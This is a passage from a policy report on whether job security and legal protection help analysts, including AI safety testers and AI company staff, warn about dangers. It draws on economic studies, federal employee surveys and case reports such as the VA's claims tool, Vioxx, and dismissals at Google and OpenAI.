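Job security may matter before an analyst has anything to object to, because the analyst must first learn enough to notice the danger. Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) uses a game-theoretic model of a legislature and an official to show how tenure can encourage that learning.

The game has two periods. In each, the result of a policy depends partly on what the official decides and partly on circumstances that only an expert can foresee. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about the policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell which. The official first decides whether to do the work of becoming an expert. After the first period, she decides whether to stay in government or leave for a better-paid job. If she wants to stay, she keeps her job with a probability that Gailmard and Patty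 call ρ, which is higher when tenure is more secure. The legislature chooses how much discretion to give her in each period.

In simplified form, a zealot becomes an expert only if

gain in the first period + ρ × (gain in the second period − pay given up by staying) > cost of learning.

The gain is the improvement her expertise makes in policy, as she sees it. Suppose learning takes 10 units of effort, and expertise is worth 6 units to her in the first period and another 6 in the second after subtracting the lost pay. If she has an 80 percent chance of keeping her job, she expects 10.8 units and decides to learn, but with a 50 percent chance she expects 9 and doesn't. Gailmard and Patty prove that, in general, the more secure her tenure, the more effort she is willing to put into becoming an expert.

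Tenure produces experts only if the legislature also gives them more influence over policy, since otherwise a zealot has no reason to accept lower pay. An analyst with a secure job gains little by mastering a new kind of system if nobody reads the analyst's reports.

Critics of tenure complain that it keeps people who do little work. In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers never become experts, but they leave after the first period because the model assumes that everyone can earn more outside government. If the government outbid private employers, slackers would stay, and the legislature would be paying officials who never learn. The assumption about outside pay may not hold for the employees critics have in mind, whose work may be too poor to get them a better offer. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that tenure removes one way of motivating staff, but they leave this drawback out of their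 model.

In the model, the officials who become experts are the ones with strong policy views, and they use their discretion to move policy toward what they prefer. Gailmard and Patty call this "politicized competence", and the legislature in their model cannot get neutral experts. A supporter of Schedule Policy/Career could cite this as a reason to make such officials easier to dismiss. But if tenure becomes too insecure in the model, even these officials stop acquiring expertise, and the legislature has no experts left.

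How well the argument applies to AI testing depends on whether testers' expertise is useful outside government. In the model, tenure encourages officials to learn because at least some of what they learn is worth less elsewhere. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) similarly conclude that agencies need different personnel rules depending on whether private employers value what their staff have learned. AI companies would pay well for most of a federal tester's skills, so she has reason to acquire them with or without tenure. The argument is stronger for knowledge that only the government can use, such as how to turn a test result into a safety rule.

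This game gives a reason to think that officials with secure jobs will know more, but nobody in it blows the whistle, and an official who knows about a danger may still keep it to herself.

### When losing a job becomes less costly

Changes in unemployment benefits can be used to test whether the consequences of being fired deter employees from complaining. Higher benefits make losing a job easier to bear, though they don't stop an employer from firing someone who complains. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in benefits and counted the safety complaints that employees at individual workplaces filed with the regulator. They found that higher benefits led to more complaints, violations and penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by weak employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring.

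The extra violations are important because they suggest that employees with nothing to lose were not simply complaining more about trivial things. A worker with a grudge cannot make an inspector find a violation. A seminar abstract for the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, also rules out the possibility that higher benefits increased misconduct. It estimates that a law preventing all job losses among whistleblowers would raise complaints by 36.9 percent.

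That estimate comes closest in this literature to the effect of complete job security. It implies 369 more complaints for every 1,000. But the researchers observed only people whom dismissal would have hurt somewhat less, and extrapolated from them to what would happen if employers could not dismiss people at all.

The complaints also differ from an analyst's dissent. A worker who reports an unguarded machine is often protecting herself, and the regulator can inspect the machine and order the employer to fix it, whereas an analyst who thinks a release is premature is usually protecting strangers, and there may be no rule for an inspector to enforce. The study supports protecting an AI employee from a large financial loss, but unemployment benefits would barely affect one with $1.25 million at stake.

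A second test measures silence about sexual harassment indirectly, through the charges that employees do file. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, examined charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. They reasoned that when being fired would hurt employees more, those with weaker evidence would stop filing. The remaining charges would be stronger on average, so the agency would find merit in a larger share of them.

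North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits by half after the Great Recession. Dahl and Knepper found that workers there then became more selective about filing charges, and the share of charges with merit rose by more than 30 percent (for example, from 20 percent to more than 26 percent). Industry unemployment had a much smaller effect. Each additional percentage point raised the share by 0.5 to 0.7 percent, so a five-point rise would increase it by only about 3 percent. The effect was larger in industries that employed more men and in workplaces with more male managers.

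This method detects underreporting only indirectly, but it avoids asking people why they kept quiet. It also shows that a high success rate can be a bad sign. If most retaliation claims under SB 53 succeed, one explanation will be that only employees with overwhelming evidence dare to bring them.

Employees also respond to rewards. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied what happened after appeals-court decisions made such lawsuits more profitable. Whistleblowers filed more of them, and the government joined a larger share, which suggests that the extra cases were not weaker. It would be hard to copy this for technical dissent. In a fraud case, a court can decide whether a company billed for work it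 never did, and the recovered money pays the reward. If an analyst persuades a company to delay a lawful but dangerous release, there is no recovered money to pay her from.

### Limits on dismissal and workplace injuries

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) tests the effect of restricting dismissal itself. It examines an exception to at-will employment under which courts forbid dismissals that violate public policy, the kind of claim Gordon Tameny brought against Atlantic Richfield. Only California had this exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, the study compares the change in injuries in states that had adopted it with the change over the same period in states that had not.

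Injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13 percent after a state adopted the exception, according to the 2022 version of the paper. The fall began the year after adoption and lasted several years. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the spread of the exception accounts for about 14 percent of the nationwide decline in fatal injuries over the period. They also find that employers complied better with safety regulations, which supports their view that employers made workplaces safer once they could no longer silence injured or worried workers by firing them.

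Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker effects. Statutes against firing whistleblowers seemed to reduce injuries, but the result varied with the method of analysis. Statutes against firing people who claimed compensation for injuries had no measurable effect on average. The statutes worked better in states where employers faced larger penalties. An employee who sues under the court-made exception can seek punitive damages, which may far exceed her lost wages. The federal ban on retaliation against people who complain about workplace safety carries no fines. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10 percent of the federal safety inspectors surveyed said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

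By this standard, SB 53 may have little effect on companies until a court awards an employee substantial damages under it.

The exception also reduced injuries more at unionized employers, even though union contracts usually require cause for dismissal anyway, and less in states whose laws had weakened unions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that unions told workers about their rights and helped them file claims. If they are right, an analyst may need both a legal protection and someone to help her use it. The two testing jobs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are outside the union bargaining unit, and an analyst at an AI company would normally have to find her own lawyer.

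The study measured injuries but did not measure how often workers gave warnings. The exception protected workers who claimed compensation as well as those who reported dangers. Compensation claims raise employers' insurance premiums, which gives employers a reason to prevent accidents, so some of the improvement may have come from claims rather than warnings. The improvement was also in the employees' own safety, while an AI safety analyst is mainly trying to protect the public.

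### What personnel managers saw when states removed tenure

State governments have tried reforms closer to Schedule Policy/Career. Georgia made all new state employees at-will from July 1996. *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* (2025), a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues for similar federal changes. It says that about 20 states have adopted some version of this reform and that most researchers consider the effects positive or, at worst, neutral.

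Much of the evidence on dissent comes from surveys of personnel managers. In *At-Will Employment in Government*, Coggburn (2006) surveyed the human resource directors of Texas state agencies in 2005. They agreed that at-will employment made staff more responsive to administrators, but had mixed opinions about its effect on whistleblowing, risk-taking and agency performance.

*At-Will Employment in the States* (Kim and Kellough, 2014) used a 2010 survey of personnel directors in six states, including Georgia and Florida. The directors were more likely to agree with favorable statements about at-will employment than with critical ones. Those who thought employees could trust their organization to treat them fairly were the most positive. Those who believed that politicians sometimes used at-will employment to reward supporters were much more likely to agree with the criticisms. In a related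 dissertation, Kim (2010) found that personnel staff in Florida and Georgia, where the reforms had gone furthest, seemed to rate their systems as more effective or efficient than staff in Missouri and South Carolina rated theirs.

Battaglio and Condrey (2009), in *Reforming Public Management*, surveyed Georgia's state personnel professionals in 2006, ten years after the state introduced at-will employment. Respondents were fairly open to it in principle but turned against it when they saw signs of political favoritism. Battaglio and Condrey concluded that at-will employment may undermine the trust between staff and managers that good management requires. Battaglio (2010), in *Public Service Reform and Motivation*, also found that it had a significant negative effect on motivation, particularly among minorities. Coggburn, Battaglio and colleagues (2010), in *State government human resource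 professionals’ commitment to employment at will*, compared Georgia, Florida, Texas and Mississippi and found that respondents' support for at-will employment depended partly on their own experience of how agencies had used it.

These findings lend some support to the claim that tenure protects poor performers. People who handle dismissals as part of their job tend to think managers work better with more freedom, which fits with federal supervisors' doubts that they could remove a subordinate even for serious misconduct. If at-will employment had caused obvious chaos or mass political firings in every state, personnel directors would probably have noticed.

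But "responsiveness" is an ambiguous benefit. Fear of losing her job may lead an employee to answer email she used to ignore, but it may also lead an analyst to approve unsafe plans she used to send back. A personnel director would see more responsive staff in both cases. The directors also can't count warnings that employees decided not to write, and many of the directors were responsible for making the new system work. According to *Schedule F*, a guide to research on merit systems from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, the usual reasons for keeping tenure are that governments expect it to help them select good employees, develop expertise and reduce turnover. A one-time survey of personnel managers can't show how much of these benefits a state gives up.

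Georgia's reform would allow a better test, because someone hired in June 1996 had tenure and a colleague hired for similar work that August did not. Researchers could compare how often people in each group reported problems and how often they were fired for poor work. They could also study the 8,000 federal posts that President Trump reclassified in June 2026, especially at agencies where only some of the scientists with similar duties were reclassified.

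### How many federal whistleblowers meet reprisal

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) has surveyed federal employees about speaking up. Most of them have tenure, so their answers show what people fear even when an agency needs cause to remove them.

*Blowing the Whistle* (2011), by the Merit Systems Protection Board, reports the largest survey, which drew about 42,000 responses in 2010, a response rate of 58 percent. About 11 percent of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, down from 18 percent in a similar survey in 1992. Of those who had seen it, 35 percent had not reported it. Among those who had reported it, 43 percent said others had identified them as the source, and 36 percent of those identified said management had punished or threatened them.

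For every 100 employees who saw wrongdoing, about 65 reported it, 28 became known as the source, and 10 suffered or were threatened with reprisal. Those 10 were about 15 percent of everyone who reported and about 36 percent of those who became known. An analyst who objects to her own manager's decision can't be anonymous, so the 36 percent is the better guide to her risk.

Tenure does little to prevent most of the punishment that people reported, which usually fell short of dismissal. Of the roughly 400 people who reported reprisal or threats, 64 percent said managers or colleagues had shunned them, 54 percent described verbal harassment or intimidation, and half said they had received a poor appraisal. Nearly as many said they had lost an award or been moved to less desirable duties. Only 9 percent said their agency had fired them.

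The dismissal figures also give a rough check on the 2 percent chance assumed for the federal analyst. If 36 percent of identified whistleblowers faced reprisal and 9 percent of those lost their jobs, the chance of dismissal was about 3 percent. The true figure may well be higher, because the Board sampled only current employees, which left out anyone fired who had not returned to her post or found another federal job. The Board itself found the answers odd for this reason. With only 400 respondents, the margin of error was also about 5 percentage points.

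The answers describe what employees believed, and a poor appraisal after a complaint may have been unrelated to it. Most of the answers also did not concern safety. In 2010, fewer than 5 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious case involved a danger to public health or safety, while 39 percent named waste from a badly managed program. Reporting a padded budget threatens different people than trying to stop a launch does.

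Federal employees did not perceive steadily less reprisal as Congress strengthened the law. In 1980, 55 percent of identified whistleblowers said that nothing had happened to them as a result, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). That share was 37 percent in 1992, three years after the Whistleblower Protection Act, and 44 percent in 2010. Congress strengthened the Act in 2012, but the share of employees who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*. These trends make it hard to argue that the laws solved the problem, but they do not show that the laws failed, because employees who know their rights may be quicker to recognize retaliation.

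Officials who receive disclosures seem to share the employees' caution. The Board asked offices of inspectors general what they would advise someone they deeply cared about who was considering a disclosure. Many of the 24 offices that replied would encourage it, but most also warned of the consequences, especially retaliation.

### Why federal employees keep quiet

All respondents to the 2010 survey, including those who had seen nothing wrong, were also asked what would affect their decision to report a problem. Doubts about the evidence ranked first.

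| Concern that would affect the decision to some or a great extent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Whether I had sufficient proof | 74% |
| Whether it was serious enough | 58% |
| Nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Damage to relations with co-workers | 41% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Someone else had already reported it | 34% |

A safety analyst is likely to be unsure whether she has proof and whether the problem is serious, because she is predicting harm from a system that few people understand. Tenure can't resolve those doubts, but it can make a mistake less dangerous for her. A promise not to punish honest errors might help more, though SB 53 does not go that far.

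The 37 percent who worried about suspension, demotion or dismissal mostly had tenure already, so their answers are not evidence that dismissal matters little to analysts at AI companies. The figure might be much higher among at-will employees. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, found that fear of negative consequences would stop a third of them from reporting problems at work. The firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in the subject. Its figure also isn't comparable with the Board's, because a worry may affect a decision without preventing a report. Neither survey sampled AI safety staff.

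People may also describe themselves as braver than they are. In the Board's survey, 97 percent said a danger to people's lives would be important to their decision to report wrongdoing, and only 62 percent said the same of protection from reprisal. But more than a third of those who had seen wrongdoing had not reported it. The two sets of answers are not strictly comparable, because most of the actual cases involved money, but asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for counting what they did.

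The fear that nothing will change fits directly into the expected-cost calculation. The AI analyst with a one-in-five chance of being heard would object only if stopping the release was worth at least $650,000 to her. If someone at her company had the authority and independence to take her objection seriously, and her chance rose to two in five, the figure would fall to $325,000. Halving her risk of dismissal would have the same effect.

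## Federal analysts who objected: case reports

Individual cases show whether an agency took its analysts' advice, which surveys and claims data do not record. In 2021 Babatunde Oguntade, an engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), reported that an AI tool was delaying the disability claims it was supposed to speed up. The department withdrew the tool that summer, and it also removed him. It took him five more years to win the right to argue that the VA had removed him because of his report.

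### What the Veterans Affairs fellow found

The VA makes monthly payments to veterans whose injuries or illnesses began or grew worse in service. Before anyone can judge a claim, staff must enter it into a computer system. They translate the veteran's words into the department's categories, so that "ringing in the ear" becomes tinnitus, and add tags that send the claim to the right people. A tool called CAAPI did the translation automatically. According to *Using AI to reduce Veteran wait time for benefits claims*, a publicity document from the General Services Administration, it processed over 400,000 claims without human intervention.

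Oguntade came to the VA in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a program that brings technical specialists into government for short periods. According to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster*, the department took on several fellows that month to expand its work on automation. He was therefore checking a product his own office was promoting. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that the product's supporters said it cut three to five days from the wait for a decision and saved $1.5 million in labor.

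In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the tool was making wrong predictions and that the data did not support the promised gains. He then analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. In April he published a blog post about the problems, with the VA's approval. His analysis appears on a government website as GSA's *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), dated June 14. It compares claims that the tool entered with claims that staff entered by hand between January 2020 and January 2021.

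| Average per claim | Entered by the tool | Entered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Days from receipt to entry | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Days from entry to the last change in the listed conditions | 62 | 55 |
| Days from entry to the last change in special tags | 59 | 53 |
| Offices that handled the claim | 3 | 2 |
| Conditions the veteran listed | 9 | 11 |
| Days from receipt to decision | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The tool entered claims a few hours sooner, but staff then spent about a week longer adding and correcting details. Oguntade also built a statistical model of where the time went in claims that staff entered by hand. Under this model, entering every claim on arrival would save only 2.6 days. If that is right, even a perfect tool could not have saved three to five days by speeding up entry.

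The five-day gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation for individual claims was about 72 days, but in a sample of 716,000, an average gap this large would be many times the expected random error, even if the tool had handled only one claim in twenty. It is less certain that the tool caused the delay, because claims were not randomly assigned to it. Its claims listed fewer conditions, which should have made them quicker, but they may have differed in ways that were not recorded in the data. The post cautiously attributed the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies" and said the next version might be faster.

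Inside the department he was more critical of that next version. Santiago reports that the VA repackaged the tool and put it back into use without changing the classifier, the part that makes the predictions. In May he raised his objection with the chief technology officer. By July the department had withdrawn the tool, saying its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times", roughly what he had been telling the department since March. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending his appointment. The VA removed him on July 7, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

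### Whistleblower rights without tenure

Oguntade almost certainly had no tenure, because he had worked at the VA for only nine months and a fixed-term employee normally needs a year of service to gain appeal rights. With tenure, he could have made the department prove its reasons, and a satisfactory rating would have weakened its case. As a fellow, he first had to show that his warning was a protected disclosure.

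The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) dismissed his case because it found that his allegations were not enough to establish its jurisdiction. It did not rule on why the VA had removed him. He appealed, and the Federal Circuit heard oral argument in *Oguntade v. MSPB* and reversed the Board on September 22, 2026, five years and eleven weeks after his removal.

According to Santiago, the court called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". It held that he had sufficiently alleged gross mismanagement, which covers errors "not debatable among reasonable people". The VA was handling more than 1.5 million claims a year, and using an unmodified tool again on live claims could plausibly be such an error. One judge wrote in a concurrence that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog, but that the VA seemed to have been "unresponsive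 to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

This is one of the few appellate rulings about a government employee who objected to an AI system. Vaughn Standley, the Energy Department engineer who wanted a better satellite sensor, lost partly because he had not quantified the harm, whereas Oguntade had counted the days. The ruling gives a precedent to analysts who can measure how a deployed system performs against what its sponsors promised, but it helps much less if they are warning that an unreleased system might fail.

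The court ruled only on jurisdiction. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so the court did not find that the VA had retaliated, or even that the tool had slowed claims. Oguntade must now prove that he made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to his removal. He can probably prove the second point, since the official who recommended ending his appointment had heard his objection about two months earlier.

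The VA can still win by proving that it would have let him go anyway, a defense that usually succeeds. It might argue that his project had ended with the tool. His rating would weaken any claim that he did poor work, and officials who had promoted the tool had reason to resent him. The outcome may depend largely on whether the department kept other fellows whose projects had ended.

Even a complete victory might bring him little money. Fellows normally serve for a year, with possible extensions, so the VA could argue that his pay would have stopped in October 2021 in any case. Reinstatement to a project that ended five years ago would not be worth much either.

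The VA has continued to automate its claims work, and some of its staff still have doubts. In July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said VA employees had reported that claims technology was producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). A member of Congress can repeat such warnings publicly without naming the employees who gave them.

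### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham had worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 20 years when he studied Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. He was a senior scientist in the FDA's drug safety office and, unlike Oguntade, a permanent civil servant. He and his colleagues examined the records of 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. The odds of serious heart disease were about 3.6 times as high in patients on high doses of Vioxx as in patients taking Celebrex, a competing drug. Across all doses of Vioxx, the odds were about 1.6 times as high.

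Graham planned to present the results at a conference in August 2004 and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He later told the Senate Finance Committee that his managers had pressed him to soften that conclusion. One senior official had argued that Graham should change his conclusions because the FDA was not considering a warning against high doses. On September 30 Merck withdrew the drug worldwide because of its own clinical trial, in which 46 of about 1,300 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on a placebo.

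The drug was already off the market when Graham testified on November 18. He estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, and told the senators that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. The head of the FDA's drug center dismissed his figures as "junk science". The Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit giving him legal help, said that anonymous callers had tried to discredit him and that it had traced the calls to FDA managers. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee, warned the agency against punishing him.

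The FDA did not fire Graham, and the *Lancet* published his study in January 2005. In 2007 Congress gave the agency a power it had lacked during the Vioxx dispute, to order changes to the labels of drugs already on sale.

Tenure probably helped Graham keep his job, since the FDA would have had to name a cause for removing him while a Senate committee watched. He also had a lawyer and the support of a powerful senator, and the maker of the drug at issue had just withdrawn it. No court or board ever tested his rights, so his case does not show how much each factor mattered.

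Graham stayed at the FDA long enough to object again. In 2010 he led a study linking the diabetes drug Avandia to strokes, heart failure and deaths, and the FDA restricted the drug that September. Three years later it lifted most of the restrictions, after a review of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks. Tenure protects analysts like Graham before anyone knows whether they are right.

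### The FDA's device reviewers

A few years after the Vioxx hearing, nine scientists in the FDA's medical device center made a similar complaint. They wrote to Congress in October 2008 and to President-elect Obama's transition team in January 2009, alleging that managers had pressed them to change their scientific reviews and had approved devices over their objections. One of the devices was software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, a precursor to today's medical AI.

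In 2010, after confidential details about a scanning device reached the press, the agency installed software on several of the scientists' work computers to record their keystrokes and take screenshots. *The New York Times* reported in July 2012 that the software had captured messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists, some from private email accounts. The public learned the extent of the monitoring only because a contractor had left some 80,000 pages of the captured material on an open website.

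The FDA said it was looking for leaks of companies' trade secrets, which it has a legal duty to protect. It had asked the inspector general of its parent department to investigate the scientists for possible crimes. He declined, finding no evidence of a crime and noting that the law can protect disclosures about public safety.

Robert Smith, a radiologist and one of the most outspoken reviewers, worked on a contract that the FDA let expire in 2010. In January 2012 he and five others, represented by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn, sued the FDA, alleging that it had used the monitoring to harass or dismiss all six. In May 2012, more than three years after their letter to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) found their warnings serious enough to require a full investigation of the devices.

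The case led OSC to warn every federal agency in June 2012 that monitoring employees' confidential communications with OSC or an inspector general could break the law. The warning protects later analysts better than it protected Smith, but it does not rule out monitoring in general. An AI company has as much reason as the FDA to guard its secrets, and it can usually read what its staff write on its machines.

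### The EPA dissent letter

On June 30, 2025, more than 170 employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put their names to a "Declaration of Dissent" addressed to its administrator, Lee Zeldin, and others signed anonymously. The signers accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, dismantling its research office and creating a culture of fear. Three days later, the EPA placed about 140 of them on paid leave while it investigated. A spokesperson said the agency had a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda.

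At the end of August the EPA began to dismiss some of the signers and told dozens of others that it would suspend them for two weeks without pay. Employees can appeal a suspension to the MSPB only if it exceeds 14 days, so the agency could discipline most of these signers without having to defend its reasons there.

In December 2025 six of the dismissed employees appealed to the Board, with help from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, one of the groups that have sued over Schedule Policy/Career. They argued that the EPA had violated the First Amendment and punished them for their presumed politics. They had signed as private citizens, unlike Richard Ceballos, the prosecutor whose memo the First Amendment did not protect because he wrote it as part of his duties. The EPA objected that many had listed their official titles. A judge applying the *Pickering* balance would weigh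 the employees' interest in speaking against any disruption the letter caused.

Whistleblower law gave the signers weaker protection, because much of the letter criticizes policy and the statute generally does not cover such criticism. An employee who had reported a particular suppressed finding and the harm likely to follow from it would have had a stronger claim than one who signed a general statement with 170 colleagues. Tenure was therefore more useful to most of the signers. Those still on probation did not have it, nor would a scientist whose post the president had moved into Schedule Policy/Career.

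The EPA went ahead with the decision that the letter criticized most concretely. On July 18, less than three weeks after the letter appeared, the agency announced that it would close its research office.

### Tenure, Congress, publicity and lawyers

The employees with the least job protection were the easiest to remove. The VA could dismiss Oguntade after nine months, and the FDA only had to wait for Smith's contract to end. Graham kept his post, but the EPA dismissed career staff, so tenure evidently does not stop an agency whose leaders are willing to defend a removal or to lose the appeal years later.

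An agency can also refuse to follow the tenure rules. The Justice Department fired Elizabeth Oyer, its pardon attorney, in March 2025 after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. She was a career senior executive, and according to a filing in her case published by the legal group Democracy Forward (2025), the law required a specified reason, advance notice and a chance to respond. She also claims the department retaliated against her for raising concerns about giving guns back to a person with a past domestic violence conviction. She therefore formally had both tenure and whistleblower protection. In September 2026, eighteen months after her dismissal, she called the MSPB "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

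Attention from Congress and the press helped Graham but was not enough to protect the device reviewers. One difference is that Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx, so the FDA had little to gain by fighting him. The reviewers were still contesting approvals and faced an accusation of leaking secrets. Lawyers could not prevent the dismissals either, though without them the reviewers and the EPA staff might have had no case to pursue.

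Only Oguntade's employer reversed its decision while the analyst was still objecting to it. His objection was easy to check because the department had its own records of how long claims took. Withdrawing the tool also cost the department little, and no outside company lost a product. An AI safety analyst who wants to stop a release usually has worse evidence, and her employer has far more money at stake.

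### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Most federal employees who take such disputes to court lose, and their cases get little attention. Two physicians who gave medical opinions on veterans' disability claims raised concerns between 2013 and 2015 about mismanagement and dangers to the public. They alleged that the VA later lowered their position on its pay scale. An MSPB judge ruled on the case in 2019 and the full Board ruled in 2024. The Federal Circuit affirmed the Board's decision in December 2025 in *Abhijit Kulkarni v. MSPB* (2025). A month earlier, the same court had upheld the firing of a VA surgeon who had raised concerns about patient care, according to *Fed. Circ. Denies VA Surgeon's Wrongful Termination Appeal* (Lyskawa, 2025).

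Reporters and historians tend to choose cases in which the analyst turned out to be right. Suppose that 1,000 analysts give a warning and 100 of them are right. If half of the correct warnings but only 1 percent of the mistaken ones become famous, the public hears of 50 analysts who were right and 9 who were wrong, and concludes that about 85 percent of dissenters are right, when the true figure is 10 percent. A manager who has dealt with many false alarms may judge more accurately how often warnings are right than someone who has read about Vioxx, though he may also be too ready to dismiss the next one.

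The same selection makes objecting seem to end in dismissal more often than it does. When a manager reads a memo, agrees and postpones a release, nobody is fired and there is nothing to sue over, so there is almost no public record. Successful dissent of this kind may be common. The famous cases also omit analysts who were too afraid to write a memo, since they left no public record either.

A less biased sample would begin with the objections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a file on each differing professional opinion its staff submit, including the agency's answer. A researcher with access to personnel records could follow everyone who submitted one for five years, compare their careers with those of colleagues who had not objected, and count how often the agency changed its decision.

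## AI company staff who objected: case reports

AI companies don't publish their employees' objections, so outsiders hear mainly about people who lost their jobs or resigned. Five cases between 2020 and 2026 are fairly well documented. No court has ruled on the employer's motive in any of them, so claims that the companies punished dissent are still allegations.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the large language models that Google and its rivals were starting to build. The paper warned that training the models used a great deal of energy, that the models absorbed prejudice from web pages, and that readers could mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions,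 including a fuller account of who had criticized the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused.

On December 2, Google wrote to Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It also said that an email she had sent colleagues, complaining about how the company treated women and minorities, was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. Members of her team answered that Google often approved papers at short notice.

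Both sides agree that she would not withdraw the paper without conditions and that Google chose the date of her departure. They disagree about whether she resigned and about whether Google objected to the paper's quality or its conclusions.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized for the distrust the episode had caused, and Google later changed its procedures for reviewing research, but it did not take Gebru back. In February 2021 it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

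### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a podcast interview in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important technical secrets. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning.

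OpenAI dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI denied this and said the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation".

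He admits that he shared the document and had taken a complaint to the board. The dispute is about whether the document was confidential and which of the two acts he lost his job over. Outsiders have not seen the full text of the document or the complaint, so they cannot settle either question.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it. He refused, although doing so put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. Kokotajlo has said this equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

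The website Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

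The clause could silence people even if OpenAI never meant to enforce it. An employee who signed to protect her savings would keep quiet whether or not the company would have taken them.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June. They asked companies to stop forbidding staff to criticize them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

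Four current OpenAI employees signed the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", all of them anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees signed by name. The company had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit agreements less than two weeks earlier, but this apparently had not yet persuaded the four current employees that open criticism was safe.

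SB 53's anonymous internal channel meets part of the second request. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) meets the request to protect people who go public.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer sexually explicit conversations to adults. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, told colleagues she opposed the plan. The company dismissed her in early January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* relays the account in *The Wall Street Journal*, which relied partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI told her she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to "any issue she raised", but in that statement it did not deny that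 she had raised issues.

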